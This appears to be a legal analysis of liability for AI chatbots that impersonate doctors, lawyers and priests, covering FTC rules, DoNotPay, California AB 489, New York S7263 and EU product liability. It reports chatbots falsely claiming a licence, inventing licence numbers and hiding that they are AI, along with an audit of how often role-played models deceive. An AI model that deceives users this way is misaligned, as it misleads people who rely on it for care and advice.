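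The rule applies poorly to Emilie, because an invented psychiatrist is neither a business nor anyone's employee. A false claim to hold a state licence might misrepresent a government's endorsement, but that is a stretch, and the FTC could also challenge the claim as ordinary deception. The bigger omission is that the rule doesn't cover impersonation of private individuals. If Dr. Patel has retired, a chatbot that uses his name and photograph to sell vitamins may break other laws but probably not this rule.

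In 2024 the FTC proposed to protect individuals from impersonation too, citing AI-generated deepfakes, and it held a hearing in January 2025. By then it had decided not to proceed with another proposal, which would have made it a violation to supply others with the means to impersonate and could have affected developers whose models impersonators use. Trade associations had feared that this would make innocent suppliers strictly liable. A February 2026 copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a private site that republishes federal rules, still prohibits only the impersonation of governments and businesses.

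In its latest step, in September 2026, the FTC (2026) asked whether to update its impersonation rule to address platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. According to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026), the FTC was concerned about how platforms optimise advertisements, and it published no proposed wording. Comments are due by November 30, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*. An advertising system that learns to show fake bank notices to the people most likely to fall for them is in some ways like a chatbot that invents a licence, because in both cases the software deceives people without anyone having asked it to.

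Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026) reports over $80 million in refunds for consumers since the rule took effect, as well as the removal of 19 websites posing as the FTC. The agency hasn't said how much of that involved AI. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of obtaining refunds, but the FTC can also seek them when someone breaks one of its rules.

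### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service that wrote demand letters, contracts and small-claims complaints, and advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) alleges that the service didn't work like a human lawyer, and that the company had neither tested the quality of its documents and advice nor hired lawyers to do so. The company also allegedly claimed that it could check a small business's website for breaches of the law using only the business's email address. Its site attributed a flattering quotation to the *Los Angeles Times*, but it came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog that the newspaper hosts for young people.

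The company settled. The final order, which the commissioners approved unanimously in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the case. The order also bars the company from claiming, without good evidence, that its service performs like a human lawyer or any other professional.

The FTC accused DoNotPay of deception about the quality of its "robot lawyer", not of claiming a licence, and nobody could have mistaken the product for a human being. The same slogan would therefore have been lawful, as far as the FTC was concerned, if the product had been as good as a lawyer. A state bar might well disagree, because a title law restricts who may use the word "lawyer", however good the work is.

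Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote separately to make that distinction. He supported the case but not the California bar's claim that DoNotPay was practising law without a licence, and he noted that the FTC doesn't enforce state licensing law. He doubted that aggressive enforcement of "lawyers' monopoly on legal services" would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice.

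Competitors have had less success than the FTC. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay over the same advertising, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm couldn't show that it had lost clients or suffered any other concrete harm.

### California's AB 489

Until recently, California's title laws for health professions explicitly covered only individuals and corporations misrepresented as medical providers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Health care professions* (2025). A company could therefore argue that only its software had claimed to be a doctor.

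California's AB 489, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, lets health licensing boards enforce existing title laws against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses a protected term in its "advertising or functionality" (California Legislature, *Health care professions*, 2025). The law also forbids wording in such a system that implies a licensed human is providing its advice or care. Each use of a prohibited term or wording is a separate violation, and a board can ask a court for an injunction.

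The word "functionality" is important because it extends the bill beyond advertisements, which people write, to what a chatbot says in conversation. The company could reply that a single invented licence number is a malfunction. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Health care professions* (2025) supports the broader reading, since it describes the bill as making developers and deployers responsible for violations "by the systems they develop or deploy".

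The new prohibition does not mention intent, knowledge or carelessness, which is unusual for California. The false advertising ban in the committee's summary of related laws applies only if the advertiser knew or should have known that the statement was untrue. A 2018 law on bots applies only to someone who intends to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity in order to influence a sale or a vote. Under AB 489, a board asking for an injunction would need only the transcript as evidence. A criminal case might require more, because the older title laws are criminal and courts are reluctant to convict someone who did nothing deliberate or careless.

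Suppose a health app signs every message "Nurse Kelly, RN" and sends 20 messages to each of 1,000 Californians. If each message counts as a separate violation, that makes 20,000 violations. Public prosecutors in California can seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice, so the penalty could in theory reach $50 million. A court would be unlikely to award that much for one careless signature, but the risk is a good reason to check which titles the app uses.

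AB 489 passed the Assembly by 79 votes to 0, and the Senate committee knew of no opposition. Its sponsors were the California Medical Association and a union that represents health workers, both of which have an interest in limiting who can use professional titles. Their interest matters little here, because the law lets a chatbot give health advice as long as it doesn't claim to be a licensed human. The law doesn't cover lawyers, accountants or priests.

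### Posing as clergy

The First Amendment stops the government from deciding who is a genuine minister, so no American state licenses priests, and clergy have no equivalent of the laws that protect the title of physician. A few places do punish people who pose as clergy. Alabama's statute applies to anyone who, in a public place, "fraudulently pretends by garb or outward array" to be a minister, priest, nun, rabbi or other member of the clergy. The maximum penalty is a $500 fine and a year in the county jail.

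A cartoon avatar in a clerical collar, such as Father Justin, fits very little of this wording. The collar is arguably garb, but no person is wearing it. A website is not obviously a public place, particularly if the user is at home. The statute also seems to require that the offender pretend to be a priest himself, whereas Father Justin's makers presented only the avatar as one. Most importantly, the pretence must be fraudulent, and the makers don't seem to have meant to deceive anyone.

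The result could be different for a company that shows a priest on a screen in a Mobile shopping mall, asking passers-by to donate to a parish that doesn't exist, and keeps the money. The place is public, the priest's collar is visible, and a human planned the fraud. A judge who read criminal statutes strictly might still say that nobody had dressed up. The prosecutor would probably charge theft by deception, which doesn't depend on what anyone wore.

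PriestChat is a clearer example of holding out than Father Justin was. The Pillar's *In the confessional with PriestChat* describes a website that offered conversations with four characters advertised as "actual priests" with "no AI behind them", who could hear confessions and give absolution. The site also advertised a fifth character as a fast AI bot. The founder, a computer scientist who wouldn't let the outlet publish his name, said he wanted to help people with nowhere else to turn. The site had slightly more than 13,000 visits in December 2025.

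The Pillar's reporter soon found that the priests were software. "Pastor Benjamin Clarke" claimed to be a Catholic priest, admitted under questioning that it wasn't, and later repeated the claim. "Father Jacob Whitman" at first refused absolution, saying that only a priest could give it, in person, but gave a version of it later that day. "Father Lucas" gave a version at once, using "forgive" instead of "absolve". All of them said the pope was Francis, who had died in April 2025. When the reporter claimed to be Benjamin's bishop, Benjamin accepted the claim.

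A person wrote PriestChat's promise that there was no AI, so it is easy to tell whose intent counts. The FTC could treat that promise as deceptive if the site makes money, and anyone who paid because of it could sue for fraud. PriestChat also offered absolution in writing, which Catholic Answers never did. If the founder is Catholic and knew that no priest was involved, it would be much easier to accuse him of deliberately simulating a sacrament. Alabama's statute probably wouldn't apply, because there was no clerical garb.

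### How often it happens

The best-known test, which White reported in June 2026, covered only ten chatbots. The news organisation Spotlight PA was looking for others like Emilie, and its staff used articles and message boards to pick popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter then described hypothetical symptoms to a doctor character on each and asked for a diagnosis.

Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", which had more than 37,000 "connectors", raised the possibility of depression, claimed five years of practice and gave its licence number as 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim a licence under the same conditions.

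The test shows that such claims are easy to get, but not how often they occur. White doesn't report how many conversations the reporter had with each chatbot, and one try can't distinguish a character that always makes false claims from one that makes them a tenth of the time. The results from the different sites also deserve different weight. Replika and Nomi require users to create their own characters, while Dr. Jenna was already available for anyone to find. The Replika character first said that it couldn't give medical advice, and it produced a licence number only after the reporter had told the character that it was a doctor.

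A much larger audit, published by Alex Diep in 2025, covered sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across 19,200 trials, Diep gave the models professional roles, such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser, and asked where their expertise came from. When first asked, models in the financial adviser role disclosed that they were AI about a third of the time, and those in the neurosurgeon role did so less than 4 percent of the time. The overall disclosure rate ranged from about 3 percent to about 74 percent, depending on the model. Size didn't explain the difference, since one model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) disclosed that it was AI far more often than one with 70 billion.

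In a further experiment, Diep added explicit permission to disclose to the instructions, and the rate of admission rose from about 24 percent to about 66 percent. The models could evidently answer honestly but mostly didn't because they had been told to play a part. This weakens the defence of a company that says it couldn't have prevented the claim. Permission to disclose is an incomplete remedy, though, because about a third of the answers still concealed the truth. The models Diep tested are now more than a year old, and the questions were about being human, so the results don't show how often current models invent licence numbers.

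### Whether a disclaimer helps

Open role-play is the easiest case. Suppose a man types, "Pretend you're my doctor and I'm a spy," and the chatbot introduces itself as a doctor licensed in Pennsylvania. He isn't deceived and doesn't need a disclaimer, because he set up the fiction himself. There is no deception for consumer law to correct, and under AB 489 the chatbot's words arguably don't imply to him that a licensed human is involved.

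The case gets harder when the user didn't write the character. Suppose a banner above the chat reads "Everything characters say is made up", and a frightened user asks a psychiatrist character whether the banner applies to it. The character answers, "That notice is for the other bots. I'm a real doctor." The user now has two conflicting statements from the same company, and the false one is more specific and more recent, and it directly answers her question.

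The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it would leave on a reasonable consumer, and it has long advised advertisers that a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't cure a false one. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had mailed people small cheques with fine print on the back saying that cashing one would sign them up for internet service. The court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the fine print was true. About 225,000 people and businesses cashed the cheques, and fewer than 1 percent ever logged on.

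Character.AI's banner is more visible than a disclosure on the back of a cheque, so it is in a better position than that company was. But the FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view. If Character.AI knows that many depressed teenagers talk to its psychiatrist characters, it can't rely on what an ordinary adult would understand from the banner.

California's 2018 bot law protects anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the bot is a bot, and Texas exempts legal software that carries a prominent enough notice. AB 489 has no such exception, so a disclaimer can help a company only as evidence that its words, in context, didn't imply a licensed human. "Nurse Kelly, RN" probably does imply one, even if the terms of service mention AI, while "Nurse Kelly, an AI assistant" probably doesn't.

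Warnings inside the answers would be harder to miss, but they have become rare. Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 26 percent of language models' answers to medical questions included a medical disclaimer in 2022, but only about 1 percent did in 2025. Luo's study of sales calls suggests that people take in a disclosure when it comes at the start and nothing contradicts it.

PriestChat disclosed in clause 14 of its terms and conditions that AI might wholly or partly generate the responses. The Pillar's reporter, like almost everyone, hadn't read the terms before starting, and found the clause only by scrolling that far. The clause contradicts the site's promise that there was no AI, so by the FTC's reasoning it can't cure that promise. If anything, it makes the founder's position worse, since whoever approved both statements knew that one of them was false.

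Clause 14 could also hurt the people it failed to warn. In many American states, a court can't force the disclosure of what someone tells a member of the clergy in confidence, and this privilege often extends to a listener whom the speaker reasonably believed to be clergy. A PriestChat user who confessed to a theft would want to claim that protection. The prosecutor could answer that software isn't a person, and that the user had agreed to terms disclosing the AI.

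## How fault moves to the deployer

PriestChat's founder is easy to blame because a person wrote the site's false promise. In most other cases, a model wrote the offending words and nobody at the company saw them before the user did. A user can recover money from the company, or a regulator can punish it, only if there is a legal reason to treat the output as the company's own wrong. There are several such reasons, and they apply to different companies.

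### The company broke the rule itself

The simplest approach treats the company as performing the act and the software as its tool. On this view, a company that sells automated legal documents is practising law. The best American authority for reserved acts is *In re Reynoso*, where the court found that the owner of a bankruptcy website had practised law through its program. California's AB 489 reaches the same result by statute for health titles.

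Fault moves to the deployer only if the rule's verb describes something the company did. Companies advertise, offer and sell, so rules against those acts easily apply to them. A rule against diagnosing applies less well, which is why Pennsylvania had to argue that Character Technologies practised medicine "by allowing" a character to pose as a doctor.

Older computer cases give a little support for placing fault on the deployer. In 1972 a federal appeals court held State Farm to an insurance renewal that its computer had issued. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, quotes the court's explanation: "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." But the court assumed that a computer does only what its programmers direct, which was true of the program in *Reynoso* but isn't true of ChatGPT. A court could still point to people's decision to sell a service that drafts motions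 on request. That argument is more convincing against a company that advertises legal help than against one whose general chatbot happens to give it.

### The chatbot as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit at work, even if it hired and trained them carefully. If the same rule covered chatbots, an injured user would not have to prove anything about how the company tested its system.

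People often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for the idea that fault moves to the deployer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Another page of the site contradicted this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02.

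The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website, no different from a static page, rather than as an employee. It found that Air Canada itself had been careless about what its website told customers. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, similarly classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program can't be an agent.

Vicarious liability also requires an employee who has done something wrong, and a chatbot has no duties to breach. To apply it to a chatbot, a court would have to ask whether the deployer would be liable if a human employee had given the same answer. That would in effect be a human-equivalence rule.

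Agency law fits companies that sell or use the software better than it fits the software itself, because a company can owe duties and pay damages. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that it was the agent of employers who had delegated their screening to it.

*Moffatt* is weak authority for other reasons too. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and doesn't seem to have relied on any terms of use. Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the chatbot didn't use AI.

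### Negligence

Any company that fails to take reasonable care can be liable in negligence, whatever its place in the chain. *Moffatt* was a negligence case, so the claimant had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue statement, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

The tribunal's weakest finding was that Air Canada had been careless. It inferred this mostly from the chatbot's wrong answer and from the airline's failure to explain why customers should trust one page of its site over another. Sookman thinks Air Canada might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and he expects later cases to depend on that sort of evidence.

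In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued for defamation because ChatGPT had told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. In 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She noted that the journalist hadn't believed the answer, that OpenAI warned users about errors, and that Walters hadn't shown what a more careful company would have done differently. OpenAI had offered evidence of its precautions, unlike the company that lost the earlier case.

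American courts are also reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. They make an exception for businesses that carelessly supply false information to people who rely on it, so Moffatt would have had a chance in an American court. Nippon Life would struggle to use this exception because it never relied on ChatGPT's output.

### The chatbot as a defective product

A manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous product without being careless in the ordinary sense. In the United States, a claimant who alleges a design defect usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

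A Stanford Law School article applies this test to the Nippon case by separating liability for what a system said from liability for what its designer allowed it to say. Liability for the system's statements would invite a lawsuit over every conversation. Liability for the design depends on whether the designer built controls against a foreseeable type of harm, which a court could decide once for all users. The article lists three designs that OpenAI could have used: hard-coded refusals to draw legal conclusions about a user's own situation, a notice beside each answer of what information the system lacks about the court and the case, and outside vetting before release. It adds that a manufacturer can't use a disclaimer to escape liability for an unreasonably dangerous design. On that view, OpenAI didn't protect itself when it changed its terms in October 2024 to forbid users to rely on ChatGPT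 for legal advice.

Refusal is the least convincing of the three designs. A chatbot that won't draw legal conclusions about anyone's situation would have refused the tenant who asked whether her landlord's notice was valid, and courts consider how much usefulness a product would lose under an alternative design. The article's claim that such controls existed in 2012 also predates language models, which don't follow hard-coded rules as older legal software did. A company can filter a model's answers, but the filter will miss some that it should block.

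A bigger problem for Nippon is that American product liability generally covers injury and property damage, and Nippon lost only money. Product liability is a much better fit for the parents who say a ChatGPT schedule caused their daughter's death.

The EU is about to make this route easier. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or presents themselves as its maker by putting their own name or trademark on it. The claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

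The directive also helps claimants with proof, which is often the hardest part of suing over AI. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it. The company can rebut either presumption. It also escapes liability if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but this defense would be hard to use for chatbot fabrications, which are now well known.

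The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it, address the argument that nobody wrote the AI's words. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss, a gap that matters for reserved acts. If a chatbot gives a tenant in Lyon the wrong court date and she loses her deposit, she has no claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about money that AI agents lose, and notes that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear the losses of its own agent.

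The other gap is that information doesn't count as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader was hurt, and the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot company would cite that case. The patient could reply that a chatbot that generates a dangerous dose has malfunctioned, whereas the newspaper itself worked as it should, and the recitals refer to software that causes damage "through its execution". The patient seems to have the better argument, but no court has had the chance to rule on it.

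EU directives take effect through national laws, and many governments are late in passing them. Baird (2026) found in September that three member states had finished and twelve more had drafts. A patient in a country that hasn't passed its law can't normally enforce the directive directly against a private company.

The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Lawmakers disagree about bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member dismissed the worry about innovation, saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

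### Taking away the excuse

California now bars the kind of argument Air Canada made. Its AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Under the law, a company can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable and blame someone else for part of it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims, and that no defendant was known to have succeeded with the banned excuse. Industry groups feared that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, so the final text lists the defences that survive. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

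Under AB 316, a company that left its medical chatbot untested can't defend itself by arguing that the chatbot acted on its own. A company that tested thoroughly can still argue that it took reasonable care and couldn't have foreseen the answer, though this is often the same argument in legal terms. The law doesn't create liability for a careful company. It also covers only harm to a plaintiff, so it may not apply when a medical board seeks an injunction before anybody is hurt.

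### New York's S7263

The original version of New York's S7263 is the clearest example of a human-equivalence rule. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) barred a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give "any substantive response, information, or advice", or take any action, that would break certain licensing laws if a natural person did it. The bill covered law, medicine, nursing, pharmacy, psychology, social work, engineering, architecture and several other professions, but not accountancy or the clergy.

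A proprietor was anyone, including a government body, who owned, operated or deployed a chatbot. Developers that only licensed their technology to a proprietor were exempt. A person could sue for actual damages, and could also recover legal fees if the violation was wilful. The proprietor could not avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine.

This solved the problem with the employee theory, because the court wouldn't have to decide whether software can practise medicine or owe a duty. It would instead ask whether a human who gave the same answer would have committed an offence. If so, and if the proprietor had permitted the answer, the proprietor would pay for the harm.

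Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, wanted to hold chatbots to the same standard as human impostors. She said the bill would not stop people from getting general information or professionals from consulting AI, and that chatbots could give advice as long as they didn't present it as coming from a licensed professional.

That last assurance didn't match her text. Oliver Roberts, who teaches law and runs an AI company, pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that the operative clause didn't require a false claim. Suppose a chatbot labelled "AI, not a lawyer" tells a tenant that her notice to leave is void. It has impersonated nobody, but a human who gave the same advice might be practising law, and the label would be no defence. Roberts expected companies to switch off useful features, which would hurt people who can't afford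 lawyers. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, made a similar objection about basic information.

The objection is right about tailored advice but overstated about general information. The bill covered "any substantive response" only if a human would have broken the law by giving it, and giving general information breaks no licensing law. But a company can't easily tell tailored advice from general information across millions of conversations, and would probably block both to be safe.

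Some of Roberts's other criticisms are weaker. A paralegal who drafts a memo for her supervising lawyer isn't practising law illegally, so a chatbot that does the same wouldn't be either, which undercuts his claim that the bill would disrupt lawyers' own use of AI. Courts routinely ask what an imaginary reasonable person would have done, and Nevada's ban on AI therapy uses much the same comparison, so asking courts to pretend that a machine is a human lawyer isn't as unworkable as he claimed. The definition of legal practice is the vague part, but it is just as vague for humans.

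He had a better point about the exemption for developers, because a developer often controls a model's training and safety measures while the deployer controls little beyond the instructions. But ChatGPT was the wrong example, because OpenAI operates it and the bill would have applied to OpenAI as its operator. OpenAI would have been exempt only where another company had built a chatbot on its model.

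In its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the New York State Bar Association's committee on AI backed the bill but wanted lawmakers to proceed one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake. It also doubted that websites could practically meet the bill's requirement to display the AI notice in text as large as the largest on the page.

In May 2026 the sponsors largely gave way to the critics. The New York State Senate's amended text forbids an "operator" to "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious practitioner in a way that would be illegal for a human. It removes injured users' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Disclaimers still don't shield operators from liability, and developers that license out their technology are still exempt. A new exemption protects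 an operator whose user deliberately got around its terms or safeguards.

The amended bill applies only to operators who act "knowingly". It presumes that an operator knows a chatbot can't lawfully practise, so ignorance of licensing law is no excuse, but it doesn't presume that the operator knows what its chatbot has been claiming. If Emilie had invented a New York licence number on a Monday and a user had complained on Tuesday, the company would not be liable on Monday but would face liability by the end of the week if it had done nothing. AB 489 is much stricter because it doesn't mention knowledge. The knowledge requirement also gives companies a reason not to look closely at their transcripts, unless courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

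LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that the Senate sent the amended bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and lists no action since. The matching Assembly bill had reached its final stage four days earlier. Lawmakers adjourned that week, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* doesn't list S7263 among the AI bills they passed. The two-year session ends on 31 December, so Gonzalez would have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

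New York did pass a narrower law for children, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that it prohibits about a dozen features of companion chatbots for users under 18. The attorney general can sue for damages or to have the chatbot shut down. According to MultiState, the prohibited features include those that mislead children about whether the chatbot is human.

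### A developer, an app operator and a clinic

Suppose a developer called Corvid builds a language model. Lantern licenses the model, adds instructions to "talk like a friendly doctor", and supplies the resulting chatbot to clinics. The Hollis Road clinic puts the chatbot on its website as the Hollis Road Assistant. A patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether he can also take an antibiotic left over from last year. The chatbot introduces itself as Dr. Lane and tells him he can. The combination causes severe bleeding, which costs him $80,000 in hospital bills and lost wages.

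Who pays depends on the route and on where the clinic is.

| Route | Corvid (model) | Lantern (app) | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title law (California's AB 489) | Arguably owes the state | May owe the state | May owe the state |
| Chatbot as employee | Nothing | Nothing | All $80,000 |
| Negligence | Pays if it was careless, e.g. hid a known flaw | Pays if it never tested the doctor persona | Pays if it never checked the answers |
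| American product liability | Pays if the model itself was defective | Pays if the app's design was defective | Probably nothing, since it sells care and not software |
| EU directive | Pays if the model itself was defective | Pays if the app was defective | Probably pays too, because its name is on the app |
| S7263, original | Exempt | Exempt if it only licenses the app | All $80,000 |
| S7263, amended | Exempt | Exempt if it only licenses the app | Owes the state, and only if it knew |

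In California, AB 316 would stop all three companies from defending themselves by arguing that the model acted on its own. It isn't in the table because it doesn't make anyone liable.

Under the original S7263, the whole loss probably falls on the clinic, which knows least about the software. Lantern's position is less certain than it looks in the table. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* warns that it could be hard to tell which firms in a chain "own, operate or deploy" a chatbot. If Lantern runs the chatbot on its own servers and monitors the conversations, it looks like an operator as well as a licensor.

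The clinic might recover some of the money by contract. If its agreement with Lantern caps claims at one year's fees of $6,000, the clinic must bear the remaining $74,000. European law would let the patient claim the full amount from any company liable to him, and no contract could limit the amount he can recover. But companies can mostly divide the loss among themselves by contract, so a clinic with little bargaining power could lose there too.

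If the chatbot's mistake had instead cost the patient only a $300 cancellation fee, he could not use either product route, since he would have suffered no injury. He would still have an argument like Moffatt's against the clinic, but he probably wouldn't hire a lawyer to make it.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and anyone responsible for creating the information, even in part, counts as its provider. It therefore probably doesn't protect a company whose own system composed the answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, but the court hasn't decided the question. A company has a better argument if its chatbot quotes a web page word for word, or if the claim concerns a character description that a user wrote.

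A company that claims its chatbot's words as its own protected speech undermines its defence under Section 230, which requires that the words came from somebody else. In 2024 a federal appeals court used this conflict against TikTok, reasoning that the app's recommendations were TikTok's own expression and so fell outside Section 230. Companies can avoid some of the difficulty by relying on users' right to receive information, but it isn't settled that a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025 the Florida judge in the Character.AI case said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that it was.

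If it is speech, recent Supreme Court rulings make laws like the original S7263 harder to defend. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection, although states may still regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), it sided with a Colorado counsellor who challenged a ban on conversion therapy for minors. Because she only talked to her clients, the court held that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it more strictly.

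Licensing laws are easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than Colorado's ban because they restrict who may give advice, not which opinions the adviser may express. In *Upsolve v. James* (2025), a non-profit wanted to train volunteers to help New Yorkers answer debt-collection lawsuits. The federal appeals court for New York agreed that the state's ban on unlicensed legal advice restricted the volunteers' speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny, a test many laws survive. The original S7263 would probably have faced the same test. The amended version should be even easier to defend, because states have long punished people who pose as doctors to win someone's trust.

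### Terms of use and the user's own choice

Most chatbot companies tell users not to rely on the answers. These terms protect the company most when the user took them seriously, as the journalist in *Walters* did. They don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as Nippon. Courts often refuse to enforce waivers of liability for negligence in essential services. In 1963, California's supreme court refused to enforce one that a hospital had made a patient sign before admitting him. Hollis Road's patient could make the same argument if the clinic required him to click "I agree" before he could ask about his medicine.

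The user's own choice is often a better defence. The patient could have phoned a pharmacist, and a jury in most American states could reduce his damages because he didn't. AB 316 still allows this argument, and the EU directive also lets courts reduce damages for the injured person's fault. But under the directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Its recitals treat misuse as foreseeable if it "is not unreasonable under the circumstances", and asking a clinic's chatbot about medicine is hardly misuse.

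This defence is stronger against Dela Torre, who ignored her own lawyer's advice, than against the patient. He was talking to what his clinic's website presented as Dr. Lane, and nobody had given him a reason to doubt it.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Almost all of the American rules above are state law, so a federal override could remove many of them at once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that keep them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Levy reported in October 2026 that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

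Even a broad override might leave much of this liability in place. A company that used the override to block AB 316 as an AI law could still face ordinary negligence law and the Medical Practice Act, which apply to everyone. A 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, may be the bigger threat to patients' claims. It bars many state injury claims over medical devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. Most AI devices have gone through an easier process, which usually doesn't bar those claims.

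By contrast, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators to make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse. The senators were mainly worried about cyberattacks by rogue AI agents.

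## Whether anyone is left at fault

Some philosophers think that often nobody is responsible when an AI system does wrong, whereas the senators who want companies to answer for rogue hacking assume that somebody is. The philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a wrong or harm has occurred and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for it. Their argument is a better version of Air Canada's excuse because it doesn't require the chatbot to be a legal person.

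### The argument

Matthias (2004) begins *The responsibility gap* with ordinary machines. He argues that people are responsible for what happens only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose what to do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows what a flame can do. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. When a manufacturer supplies instructions for a machine, control passes to the user, and so does responsibility.

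Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office tower whose elevators adjust themselves to the traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting, causing a large financial loss. Neither the manufacturer nor anyone in the building chose the rule the elevators were following. An engineer can inspect a traditional program line by line, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numbers that nobody can read directly. Matthias doesn't expect society to give up such machines, so he thinks it must find a way to deal with harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

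Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could pick the wrong targets, and blaming them for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander accepted a risk, as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target, but the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Trying the aircraft would be pointless, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and a machine can't suffer in a way that would move anyone to pity.

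Together, the two papers give an argument with four steps.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can sufficiently foresee or control what a learning system does.
3. The system can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible.

Suppose a company tests a health chatbot for six months, finds no false claims and releases it. A year later, the chatbot tells a patient that it is a licensed cardiologist. If the argument is sound, nobody is to blame for that false claim.

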